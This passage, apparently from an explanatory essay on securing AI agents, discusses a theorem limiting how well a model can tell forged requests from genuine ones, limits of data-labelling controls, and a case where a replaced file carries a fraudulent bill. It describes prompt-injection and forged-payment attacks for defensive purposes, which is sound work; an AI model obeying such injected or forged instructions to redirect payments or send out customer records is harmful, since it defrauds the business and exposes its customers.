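where *D* measures how different genuine and forged texts are, from 0 if nobody could tell them apart to 1 if anyone always could. If *D* is 0.2 and the assistant accepts 90% of genuine requests to send invoices to a new address, it must accept at least 70% of the forged ones. The theorem leaves room for progress against injected commands, which rarely resemble ordinary business records. It offers little hope against a forged change of address that looks exactly like a real one.

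Outside enforcement also has limits. A company has to label its data correctly and decide in advance which flows to allow, and strict rules can stop half the useful work. The labels also stop protecting data once it reaches a supplier, where, as Reid and colleagues stress, controls are beyond one organisation's reach. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends combining fixed controls with trained models and classifiers. The wholesaler could reserve its strictest rules for actions it can't undo, such as sending customer records outside the company, and leave searching and drafting to the model's judgement.

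Neither approach would solve the problem of the bill in the replaced file. The user wanted the agent to follow the file, so a model that obeyed it would be doing its job, and a rule that blocked every such payment would also block legitimate ones. The CaMeL paper excludes this case from the attacks its system defends against. The wholesaler would have to verify who wrote the bill before paying it, perhaps by phoning the supplier.
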